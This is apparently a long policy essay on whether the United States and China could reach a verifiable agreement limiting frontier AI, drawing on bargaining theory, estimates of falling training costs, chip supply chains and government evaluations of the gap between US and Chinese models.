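Fearon agrees that inspections were an obstacle in the early Cold War. When an American diplomat assured Nikita Khrushchev that inspectors would not spy, the Soviet leader replied that a mouse in a room with cheese will go for the cheese. But Fearon thinks monitoring was not the main obstacle, especially in the 1950s, because important American officials were in no hurry to make a deal. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power without getting much in return.

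States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and each prefers different terms. Fearon models this as a contest in which both sides lose from having no deal until one gives in. Suppose the gains from cooperation are worth 1 a year and the choice is between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split. Each side loses 0.1 a year while they argue. If both discount the future by 5 percent a year and both hold out, the expected delay is four years. At 20 percent, it is one year. Patience made cheating less attractive in the repeated game, but here it makes holding out more attractive, because patient states give more weight to the future benefits of a better deal.

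Adding parties can discourage a state from holding out, because the others may go ahead without it, as France and Germany threatened to do to Britain during the negotiations on Europe's single market. Fearon notes that this threat restrains only states that the agreement does not need. The United States and China do not have to worry about being excluded from a deal on frontier AI, because a deal that lacked either country would have little point.

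Still, bargaining with more parties has its own dangers. In the standard theory, two states that know each other's strength and can keep their promises always have some settlement that both prefer to war. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows that three such states may have no settlement that all of them prefer to war. So a third party reduces one incentive to hold out but does not guarantee an agreement.

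### Why AI is hard to inspect

The American and Soviet negotiators could at least tell a ballistic missile from a civilian product. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 military technologies and found that two properties affect whether states manage to limit them. One is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The other is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If a technology is widely used, inspectors have to visit many sites and will see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

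| | Narrow use | Use throughout the military and economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range ballistic missiles: several ways to verify a deal | Warships and aircraft: states accept little inspection, but need little |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: a deal needs intrusive inspections, which states can accept | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

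Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology there, although Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that both technology and politics affect the outcome.

General-purpose AI seems to belong in the dead zone too. Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable a technology's military and civilian uses are by its physical form, how developers make it, how users deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from civilian to military use. A trained model's parameters have no distinctive physical form. Developers train one model for many purposes, and a user can switch from a civilian task to a military one by typing a different request. Integration is also high, because companies and armies use the same systems for ordinary work.

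Large data centres are easier to observe than the models inside them. A satellite can photograph the buildings and measure their heat, but it cannot show what the chips are computing. Countries might therefore be able to verify a limit on the number of data centres by counting them from outside, as with a limit on battleships, but a limit on what anyone trains in them would need inspectors or some technical substitute.

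### Expecting China to cheat

Some critics see these difficulties as a reason not to negotiate at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by an American defence think tank, argue that China wants an agreement because it "intends to cheat". In their view, American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite as precedents Chinese conduct under trade agreements, German rearmament in breach of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear treaties. They also argue that China is behind in foundation models and advanced chips, and would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up.

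Both arguments depend on cheating that goes undetected or unpunished. If the two countries both actually stopped at the same time, the United States would keep its lead, and China would have more reason to object. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a government that fully intends to cheat can be party to a workable agreement if the other side can see what it does and is ready to respond. Whether Beijing could hold its own companies to a deal is a separate question.

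The Versailles example is less helpful to Dodge and Hochberg than it looks. They write that the other powers knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to act. That was a failure of enforcement. Coe and Vaynman use the same treaty as evidence that intrusive inspection worked, since even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that it had shown whether Germany was complying. For AI, though, Dodge and Hochberg deny that inspection can work at all. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could count. (That passage comes from a section which, by their own account, an AI model largely wrote.)

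They conclude that the United States should deny chips, software and talent to its adversaries and develop AI as fast as possible. In effect, they value a lead above mutual restraint. If American leaders share this view, they would reject a deal even when certain that China would comply, so no inspection system would produce one.

### Is racing self-defeating?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of Oxford University, start from two beliefs that they think a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) requires: that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They do not defend either belief, but argue that anyone who holds both should want to avoid the race.

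If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power's deterrent, China would have to treat an American project to build it as a threat to its existence. China might steal the model's weights and keep pace, in which case the United States would gain little by racing. If it could not steal them, it might bomb or hack the data centres before the project finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if China had not noticed what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it was likely to win. Katzke and Futerman point out that if China had not noticed the stakes, the United States would have no one to race, that it is implausible that so large a project would stay secret, and that if China were confident of winning, the race would be close and leave no time for safety.

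Winning would also be dangerous. A single project is likely to pull decisively ahead of every rival only if AI improves extremely fast, which is when its developers would have the least time to learn to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else in their own country, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

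Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country then does best by holding back if it thinks the other is at least 11 percent likely to do the same, so even very imperfect verification could give it enough confidence to hold back.

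That figure is low because a lone winner gets so little. If winning alone is worth 9 instead of 2, a country needs to be at least 50 percent confident in the other's restraint. If it is worth 12, no amount of confidence is enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A concern for relative gains has a similar effect. With the original payoffs, two countries that compare themselves only with each other would prefer winning alone to mutual restraint only if r in the earlier formula were above 0.8. This fits Snidal's finding that relative gains matter much less when the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma, but an intense enough rivalry can still turn the game into one.

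Another of their examples shows how much trust even a cautious government might want. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will race. An agreement would change their minds only if it made them more than 90 percent confident that China would not build it. Katzke and Futerman reply that racing also risks war and the loss of democracy, though this changes the decision only if leaders believe those risks are large enough. If the risk of a ruinous war were 15 percent, for example, the total danger of racing would be about 24 percent, and holding back would be the better choice even without an agreement.

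They also think an agreement on superintelligence could escape the dead zone. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. But a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would yet depend on a system that did not exist. Inspections would therefore reveal fewer secrets, especially if governments kept military AI on separate sites.

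The argument is weakest where it assumes that such a project would look different from ordinary business. Frontier firms already use the largest data centres to train general-purpose models for sale. An inspector who found an enormous training run might be looking at the next chatbot, an attempt to build superintelligence, or both. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a project harder to recognise. A ban on every run above a certain size would not require anyone to guess a run's purpose, but it would also stop the commercial models that Washington and Beijing both want.

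## The case that two governments are not enough

Other countries could undo an agreement between the United States and China. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so more countries will be able to do it. An agreement may also need help from countries that have no frontier models, such as those that make the chips, even if no one else ever catches up with the two leaders.

### How fast training gets cheaper

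Researchers disagree about how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that it falls to about a third of its previous level each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists several other estimates near that rate, although some are for image recognition or for the price of using a model rather than training one.

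Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a faster rate of about six times a year. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and assumed that it depends on training compute, F, as follows:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much a developer gains by adding compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share algorithms and data. Only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of about six. But using one family alone gives a factor of four, using another gives 20, and the full range runs from one (no progress) to 50.

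The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, a researcher at MIRI, measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach various scores on the Artificial Analysis index had fallen. The median across scores was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by how much he trusted each result was nearly 60. Results for single scores ranged from 2 to almost 30,000, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also objected that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Scher's overall guess is 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. The two disagreed less than it had seemed. When they compared forecasts for one score, the commenter expected a roughly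 thirteenfold fall over the following year.

Ho reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), called it "pretty shoddy", and guessed a factor of 10, probably between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

The table applies these rates to a training run that costs $1 billion today. The last column shows how long until a developer with $100 million could match that run.

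| Yearly fall in compute | Source | Cost after three years | Wait for a $100 million developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | The 2024 study | $37 million | 25 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | $4.6 million | 15 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | $1 million | 12 months |
| 16 times | Scher's median | $240,000 | 10 months |
| 60 times | Scher's weighted average | $4,600 | 7 months |

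The bottom rows are hard to believe over three years, and Scher forecast only one year ahead. The table leaves out improvements in chips, which would cut the three-year costs by a bit more than half if each year a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing. It also leaves out staff and experiments, which would raise the costs, probably by more. Even so, the difference between a yearly factor of 3 and one of 6 matters a great deal to anyone enforcing a limit. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29,000 chips today, and after three years it would take about 1,100 at the slower rate or 130 at the faster one.

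### Whether latecomers matter

One reply is that cheaper training also advances the frontier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. More developers can reach a given level of capability (the access effect), but each developer can also get further with the same money (the performance effect). Those who spend the most therefore stay ahead and discover new abilities first.

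The leaders also keep spending more. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose that continues, and efficiency improves threefold a year for everyone. If a leader starts by spending $1 billion and a latecomer always spends $37 million, the leader starts with 27 times as much compute. After three years the latecomer can build what the leader had at the start, but the leader now has about 3,400 times as much compute.

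Past data fit this picture reasonably well. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. The compute used for the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold, while the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold. A country without much compute is therefore unlikely to take the lead, but it can follow with far less than the leaders use.

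The reply fails if the deal stops the leaders from advancing, because everyone else would continue to catch up. At the slowest rate in the table, a programme with a tenth of the leaders' budget would reach their level in about two years. That is close to the couple of years that MIRI's treaty draft gives for a joint pause without wider enforcement.

A freeze would probably slow the latecomers too, because they learn a lot from the leaders. They copy published ideas, hire researchers from leading firms, and train models on the answers of stronger ones, which is often called distillation. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho estimates that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but probably not all of it. If the leaders released nothing new, latecomers could still use distillation to approach the frozen level, but it would do little to help them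 pass that level.

The reply also fails if the older ability is already dangerous. If a model that can help someone make a biological weapon costs $1 billion to train today, it will still be dangerous when it costs $37 million, even though the leaders will have something better by then. Pilz and colleagues think that better models might help in cybersecurity, by finding weaknesses before attackers do, but that biotechnology may favour the attacker even when the defender has better models. They think governments can use the time between the leaders' discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to prepare. A two-party deal could lengthen that time, but the ability would still spread eventually.

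How much latecomers matter therefore depends on what the deal is for. They hardly affect an incident channel, which works even if others catch up, but they are a serious problem for a cap on training. Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, thinks in *The Closing Window* that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if, for example, someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. Barnett says that governments wanting to restrain progress for more than a few months would probably have to restrict AI research too, and would then also need the cooperation of any country researchers might move to.

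A country can also download an open-weight model instead of training its own, and Epoch AI estimates that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. The two governments could do a lot about this particular problem by themselves, because Chinese firms now publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

### Who might join the frontier

Mistral is the most obvious candidate, since it already trains general-purpose models and has recruited researchers from OpenAI. Several governments also support national programmes. India chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model in April 2025, and South Korea chose five teams for a similar job that August. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi publishes the Falcon models, and Japan supports domestic developers.

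None of them is close to the lead. Even the best model with public weights scored only 32 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, against 58 for the leader. These programmes lack compute. Chatham House, a British research institute, reports that the United States and China together spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined. If Ho is right that firms with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot fully catch up, most national programmes have little chance of reaching the frontier while it keeps advancing.

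Countries far behind the leaders have a better chance of matching older frontier models than current ones. In Scher's data, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was the first model to score at least 25 on the index as it then stood, in July 2024. A year later LG's EXAONE 4.0, a South Korean model with 1.2 billion parameters, also reached that score. The commenter who had criticised Scher's method could not explain how such a small model did so, and training aimed at benchmarks may have helped. Still, the example suggests that a country far from the lead can reproduce what the leaders had a year or so before.

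Most of these countries also depend on one of the two powers. The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres, but the most advanced chips they install are largely American designs. The United States could make further supplies conditional on following the rules. This pressure would work less well on programmes that already manage with few new chips.

### The countries that make the chips

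A limit on training depends on knowing where the chips are, and most of the companies that make them are outside the United States and China. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the treaty draft, therefore regards countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands as key members alongside the two powers. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips in a couple of plants in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The chips' memory comes from two South Korean companies and one American company.

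These countries may not need a vote, since in MIRI's draft they would carry out what the two-member council decided. Two governments might therefore be enough to decide on a deal but not to put it into effect. Taiwan would probably have to take part under some arrangement other than ordinary membership, because Beijing regards it as part of China and objects to treaties that treat it as a state.

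Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that even a coalition with all the chip makers would last long. They call the nuclear regime an export cartel, and say that cartels work only when members control something nobody else can get. They think AI has no equivalent of the plutonium or enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American controls, and Chinese firms may eventually make their own. States will also need fewer controlled chips if open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most companies and armies.

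Much of this evidence is about keeping chips from China. It would be weaker if China were a party, because the country most likely to break the cartel would then be a member. The MIRI team estimates that if the United States, China and their close allies formed a coalition, it would be virtually impossible for any outsider to produce the most advanced AI hardware. The objection about efficiency remains, because anyone who needs fewer chips, or can use older ones, is harder to cut off.

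Horowitz and Kahn prefer international standards like those the International Civil Aviation Organization sets for air travel. Almost every country belongs to that organization, so their alternative to a nuclear-style regime would also involve far more than two governments.

The United States has begun to organise some of the chip-making countries through a partnership called Pax Silica. Chatham House describes it as a coalition based on shared interests in secure supply chains and economic advantage rather than common values. That makes joint controls on chips look more practical. But China is not a member, and a deal with Beijing would require the members to treat a country they have so far competed against as a partner.

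### The countries where the chips are

Controlling new production does not cover chips that companies have already sold. Barnett thinks these are considerably harder to track than new ones, although most AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centres. Even a small share of chips left outside a deal may be enough for large training runs. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and a deal covered 99 percent of them, the other 200,000 could carry out nearly seven training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time.

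Countries outside the deal could also help members cheat. The MIRI team points out that a government that had promised to stop could secretly move its research to a country that had not, and that this possibility would weaken trust between the two powers. Firms in countries that never signed would also have lower costs, giving firms in member countries a reason to lobby against the deal.

An agreement would need far more countries if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model before the agreement took effect. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that governments would then have to monitor even small clusters, which he thinks may be too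 difficult.

The MIRI team argues that a deal can work without every country. Member countries would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund or assist banned research anywhere in the world. If a country outside the agreement still moved towards superintelligence, members would respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware. This might stop such a country, but it also means that a group led by two governments would claim the right to use force against countries that had never agreed to its rules.

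### Countries that did not write the rules

Many governments object to having others decide about AI on their behalf. The objection is partly that a government with no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it, for example by admitting inspectors or policing its data centres. It is also about fairness, because an AI disaster could kill people in countries that had no say in whether anyone took the risk. Most countries have had little say so far. In 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI examined seven recent international initiatives on governing AI and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of them.

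The UN has since created two bodies in which those countries have a place, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess the evidence, and the dialogue is open to every government. Neither body can make binding rules. The General Assembly also restricted both to non-military matters, so they could not settle what the two powers fear most from each other.

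China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Announcing it in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang said that AI risked becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and that every country should have an equal right to use it. A private settlement between Beijing and Washington would put China in the kind of exclusive group it criticises. It is also unclear whether the organisation would do much to restrain anyone. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes, an objection that would apply to inspectors from a global body as much as to American ones. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI.

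Other governments mostly want access to the technology. According to Chatham House, many countries in the global South prioritize getting computing power, data and other infrastructure, and depend on the United States or China for the technology. Middle powers (countries with some influence but no frontier models of their own) worry about losing access to the best systems, which has made them less keen on strict rules. The European Union has shifted from safety towards competitiveness, partly because it fears a backlash from Washington.

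This weakens the claim that a wider agreement would be safer. If most excluded governments want more AI, admitting them to the negotiations could produce looser limits. Chatham House makes a related criticism of the UN, where the need for consensus tends to reduce agreements to what the least willing member will accept. But governments that mainly want access to AI stand to gain from a deal that offers it. The MIRI team proposes letting members use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial purposes and giving poorer countries technical help.

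Such an offer might satisfy a government that wants AI for its hospitals or tax office. It would appeal less to one that wants its own frontier industry, because the deal would forbid that government from building what American and Chinese firms already have. South Korea and the Gulf states have their own programmes to protect, and South Korea also makes much of the memory that chip controls would depend on.

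## How far apart leading US and Chinese models are, and what that does to bargaining

The limits a government will accept depend partly on how far ahead or behind it thinks it is. In 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones ranged from almost nothing to about eight months, sometimes for the same model.

### Turning scores into months

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Chinese models have trailed US models on the index by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

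There are two ways to convert a gap in points into months. One is to divide the gap by how fast the best score is rising. If the best score rises 15 points a year, a 5-point gap is four months. The other is to count the months between the first American model to reach the Chinese model's score and the Chinese model itself. The two methods would give the same answer if progress were smooth, but scores jump when companies release new models.

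Epoch AI gives Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, a score of 149.9, level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Kimi K2.6 came out two weeks later and scored 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. At 15 points a year, the extra 1.7 points should be worth about six weeks of progress, but they cut the apparent lag by three months because American scores had hardly moved between August and mid-November 2025. The scores are also uncertain, and the range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, or almost nine months of progress at the same rate.

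The four-month average for open-weight models may therefore be too short. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap underlying that average to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

### What government testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five areas, including cyber, software and mathematics. It put the model about eight months behind leading US models.

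CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, weighting the five areas equally, and scales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. DeepSeek V4 should therefore solve a task 7 percent of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it half the time, and 88 percent of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it 99 percent of the time. This makes the gap in success rates much smaller on easy tests. On one set of high-school competition problems, DeepSeek scored 96 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent, while on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language, they scored 44 and 78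 percent.

CAISI estimates the gap in months by looking for an older American model that performed about as well, which for DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did better with its next model, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber capabilities, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

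Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind. On the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse. UK AISI summarised the lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

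A lag in months shows how old the matching American model is, but not how much American models have improved since. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had measured. So when GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, it was still far behind the best. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 and Mythos Preview at 57. UK AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

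Moonshot's Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. None of Kimi's 41 attacks achieved the most serious result, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20. On the simulated network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American leaders, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its overall cyber rating is less certain than those of other models because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

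### Rankings in which the gap nearly disappears

The two countries are almost level on other measures. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, a gap of 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Stanford's 2026 AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7 percent in April, Caixin Global reported.

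On the Artificial Analysis index in October, however, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 against the leader's 58, a gap of 45 percent. On another composite test it was 3 percent behind. These percentages mean little without knowing how hard each test's questions are.

User votes also favoured China. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Arena voters ranked it above Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the US lead might have collapsed. UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber results six days later.

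| Measure | Chinese model | Distance from the American lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's index, average since 2023 | Best Chinese model of the day | 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight model of any country | 4 months, or 8 points |
| CAISI, all subjects, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months |
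| CAISI, all subjects, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, cyber only, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 points |
| LiveBench, October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 percent |

### Why the measures disagree

The measured gap depends partly on the choice of tests. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Kimi K3 did much worse on cyber tests, but these cover a single skill, and UK AISI says that its cyber results do not carry over to other skills.

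Developers may also train on material that resembles public tests. DeepSeek V4 was only 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public coding test, but 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. The difference could mean that DeepSeek prepared for the public test, or that PortBench is better at separating strong models from middling ones. The scores of OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini fit the second explanation, because it got 73 and 41 on the same two tests, almost the same as DeepSeek's 74 and 44. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index also grew when the index moved to private questions, but a change in difficulty could explain part of that.

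Results also depend on how much computing power a model can use on a task. CAISI and UK AISI measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and give competing models equal limits. But the same number of tokens can cost much more with one model than with another. A full run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Scores also depend on the prompt. CAISI used one that Zhipu recommended for mathematics, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so the gap between what ordinary users can do with American and Chinese models is probably smaller than its cyber results suggest.

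The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, of using distillation to copy American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Beijing calls the accusations unfounded. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

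A model that can break into a hospital's network is just as dangerous if it learned to do so from another model's answers, a process called distillation. But distillation matters for forecasting the gap. If Chinese firms rely on American answers, they will fall further behind when American firms block the copying or release less. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months as Washington cracks down on distillation and chip exports. Copying may also work better for some skills than others, which The Decoder suggests may explain Kimi K3's poor cyber results. One plausible reason is that public versions of American models refuse many cyber requests, which leaves few answers to copy.

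Finally, all these comparisons use models that companies have let others test. In the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one user put the gap at under two months, because Kimi K2.6 had slightly outscored Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. Another user replied that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot had probably released Kimi within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and guessed that this alone made the true gap about six months. Two governments negotiating a limit on training would care more about the models each country's firms have than the ones they sell, and neither government can easily see the other country's unreleased models.

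### Who does the measuring

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also controls chip exports to China, and it headlined a 2025 evaluation with the "Shortcomings and Risks" of DeepSeek's models. But CAISI chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results, ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check for errors. UK AISI, using different short tasks, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber. And either result could serve the US government, since a large lead suggests that export controls work, while a small one is an argument for tightening them.

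UK AISI mainly wants to know how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download models with today's best cyber abilities. The lag of open-weight models is the right measure for that purpose, but it only approximates China's lag. Developers pick the benchmarks they report. Bloomberg Intelligence writes for investors, and its 3 percent figure soon appeared in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily.

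The estimates that deserve the most weight come from broad sets of tests that the models' developers did not choose. They put leading Chinese models roughly six to eight months behind leading US models in general ability over the first half of 2026, with a shorter lag on some cyber tasks.

### Equal limits from unequal positions

If two countries are level, an identical limit on both keeps them level. If one is ahead, the effect depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States leads by 7 points and both countries advance by 14 points a year, so China is six months behind. A freeze on all progress would preserve the American lead. A common ceiling 10 points above the best American model would eliminate it, because American firms would reach the ceiling after about nine months and Chinese firms would reach it six months later. Washington would therefore prefer the freeze and Beijing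 the ceiling. If the two were level, they would have no reason to disagree on this point, so by this reasoning a gap of zero favours a deal.

A lead also gives the leader the option of slowing down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If the lead is L months and the leader continues at a fraction s of its normal speed, China catches up after

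L / (1 − s) months

With a seven-month lead, US firms could stop completely for seven months, or work at half speed for fourteen, before Chinese firms caught up. The lead might last longer, since Chinese firms would have fewer new American models to copy. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that President Trump attacked Amodei's call to slow down but agrees with him about keeping China behind.

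But a government that can slow down alone needs a treaty less, and one that is ahead may see no reason to slow down. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes his adviser David Sacks as saying that relying on Chinese promises nobody could verify would "hand the whole ball game to China". If leading countries are reluctant to give up their advantage, a treaty is more likely when the lead is small or gone.

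### When both sides think they can win

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the current, fairly small gap is an obstacle to cooperation. According to the broadcaster VOA, he says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House and earlier worked on arms control with Russia. In the Council's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he called a deal "extremely unlikely today" but said Washington could take steps to make one more likely later.

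A simple model shows why a small gap might be worse for bargaining than either parity or a large gap. Suppose winning the race is worth 100, each side loses 10 by racing whoever wins, and a deal would divide the 100 between them. Neither government will accept less than it expects to get by racing.

| Situation | US estimate of its chance | Chinese estimate of its chance | Least each would accept | Left over for a deal |
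| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both see that they are level | 50% | 50% | 40 and 40 | 20 |
| Small US lead, China expects to catch up | 80% | 45% | 70 and 35 | −5 |
| Large US lead that both recognise | 90% | 10% | 80 and 0 | 20 |

In the middle row, the two sides' estimates add up to 125 percent. A deal is possible only if the total is 120 percent or less, so no division can satisfy both. The outcome therefore depends on whether the two governments agree on their chances, and a small gap between their models makes it easy to disagree. Conflicting measurements make it even easier, since an American official can cite the eight-month gap CAISI found and a Chinese official can cite the 3 percent gap on LiveBench.

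McGuire's argument implies that a deal becomes more likely if the US lead grows until Beijing no longer believes it can catch up. That deal would be unequal, though. In the bottom row, the United States would refuse anything below 80, including the even split it would accept at parity. The model also works only if the two countries can divide what is at stake, and a military advantage is hard to divide. Its middle row depends on McGuire being right about what Chinese leaders believe, which he judges from outside.

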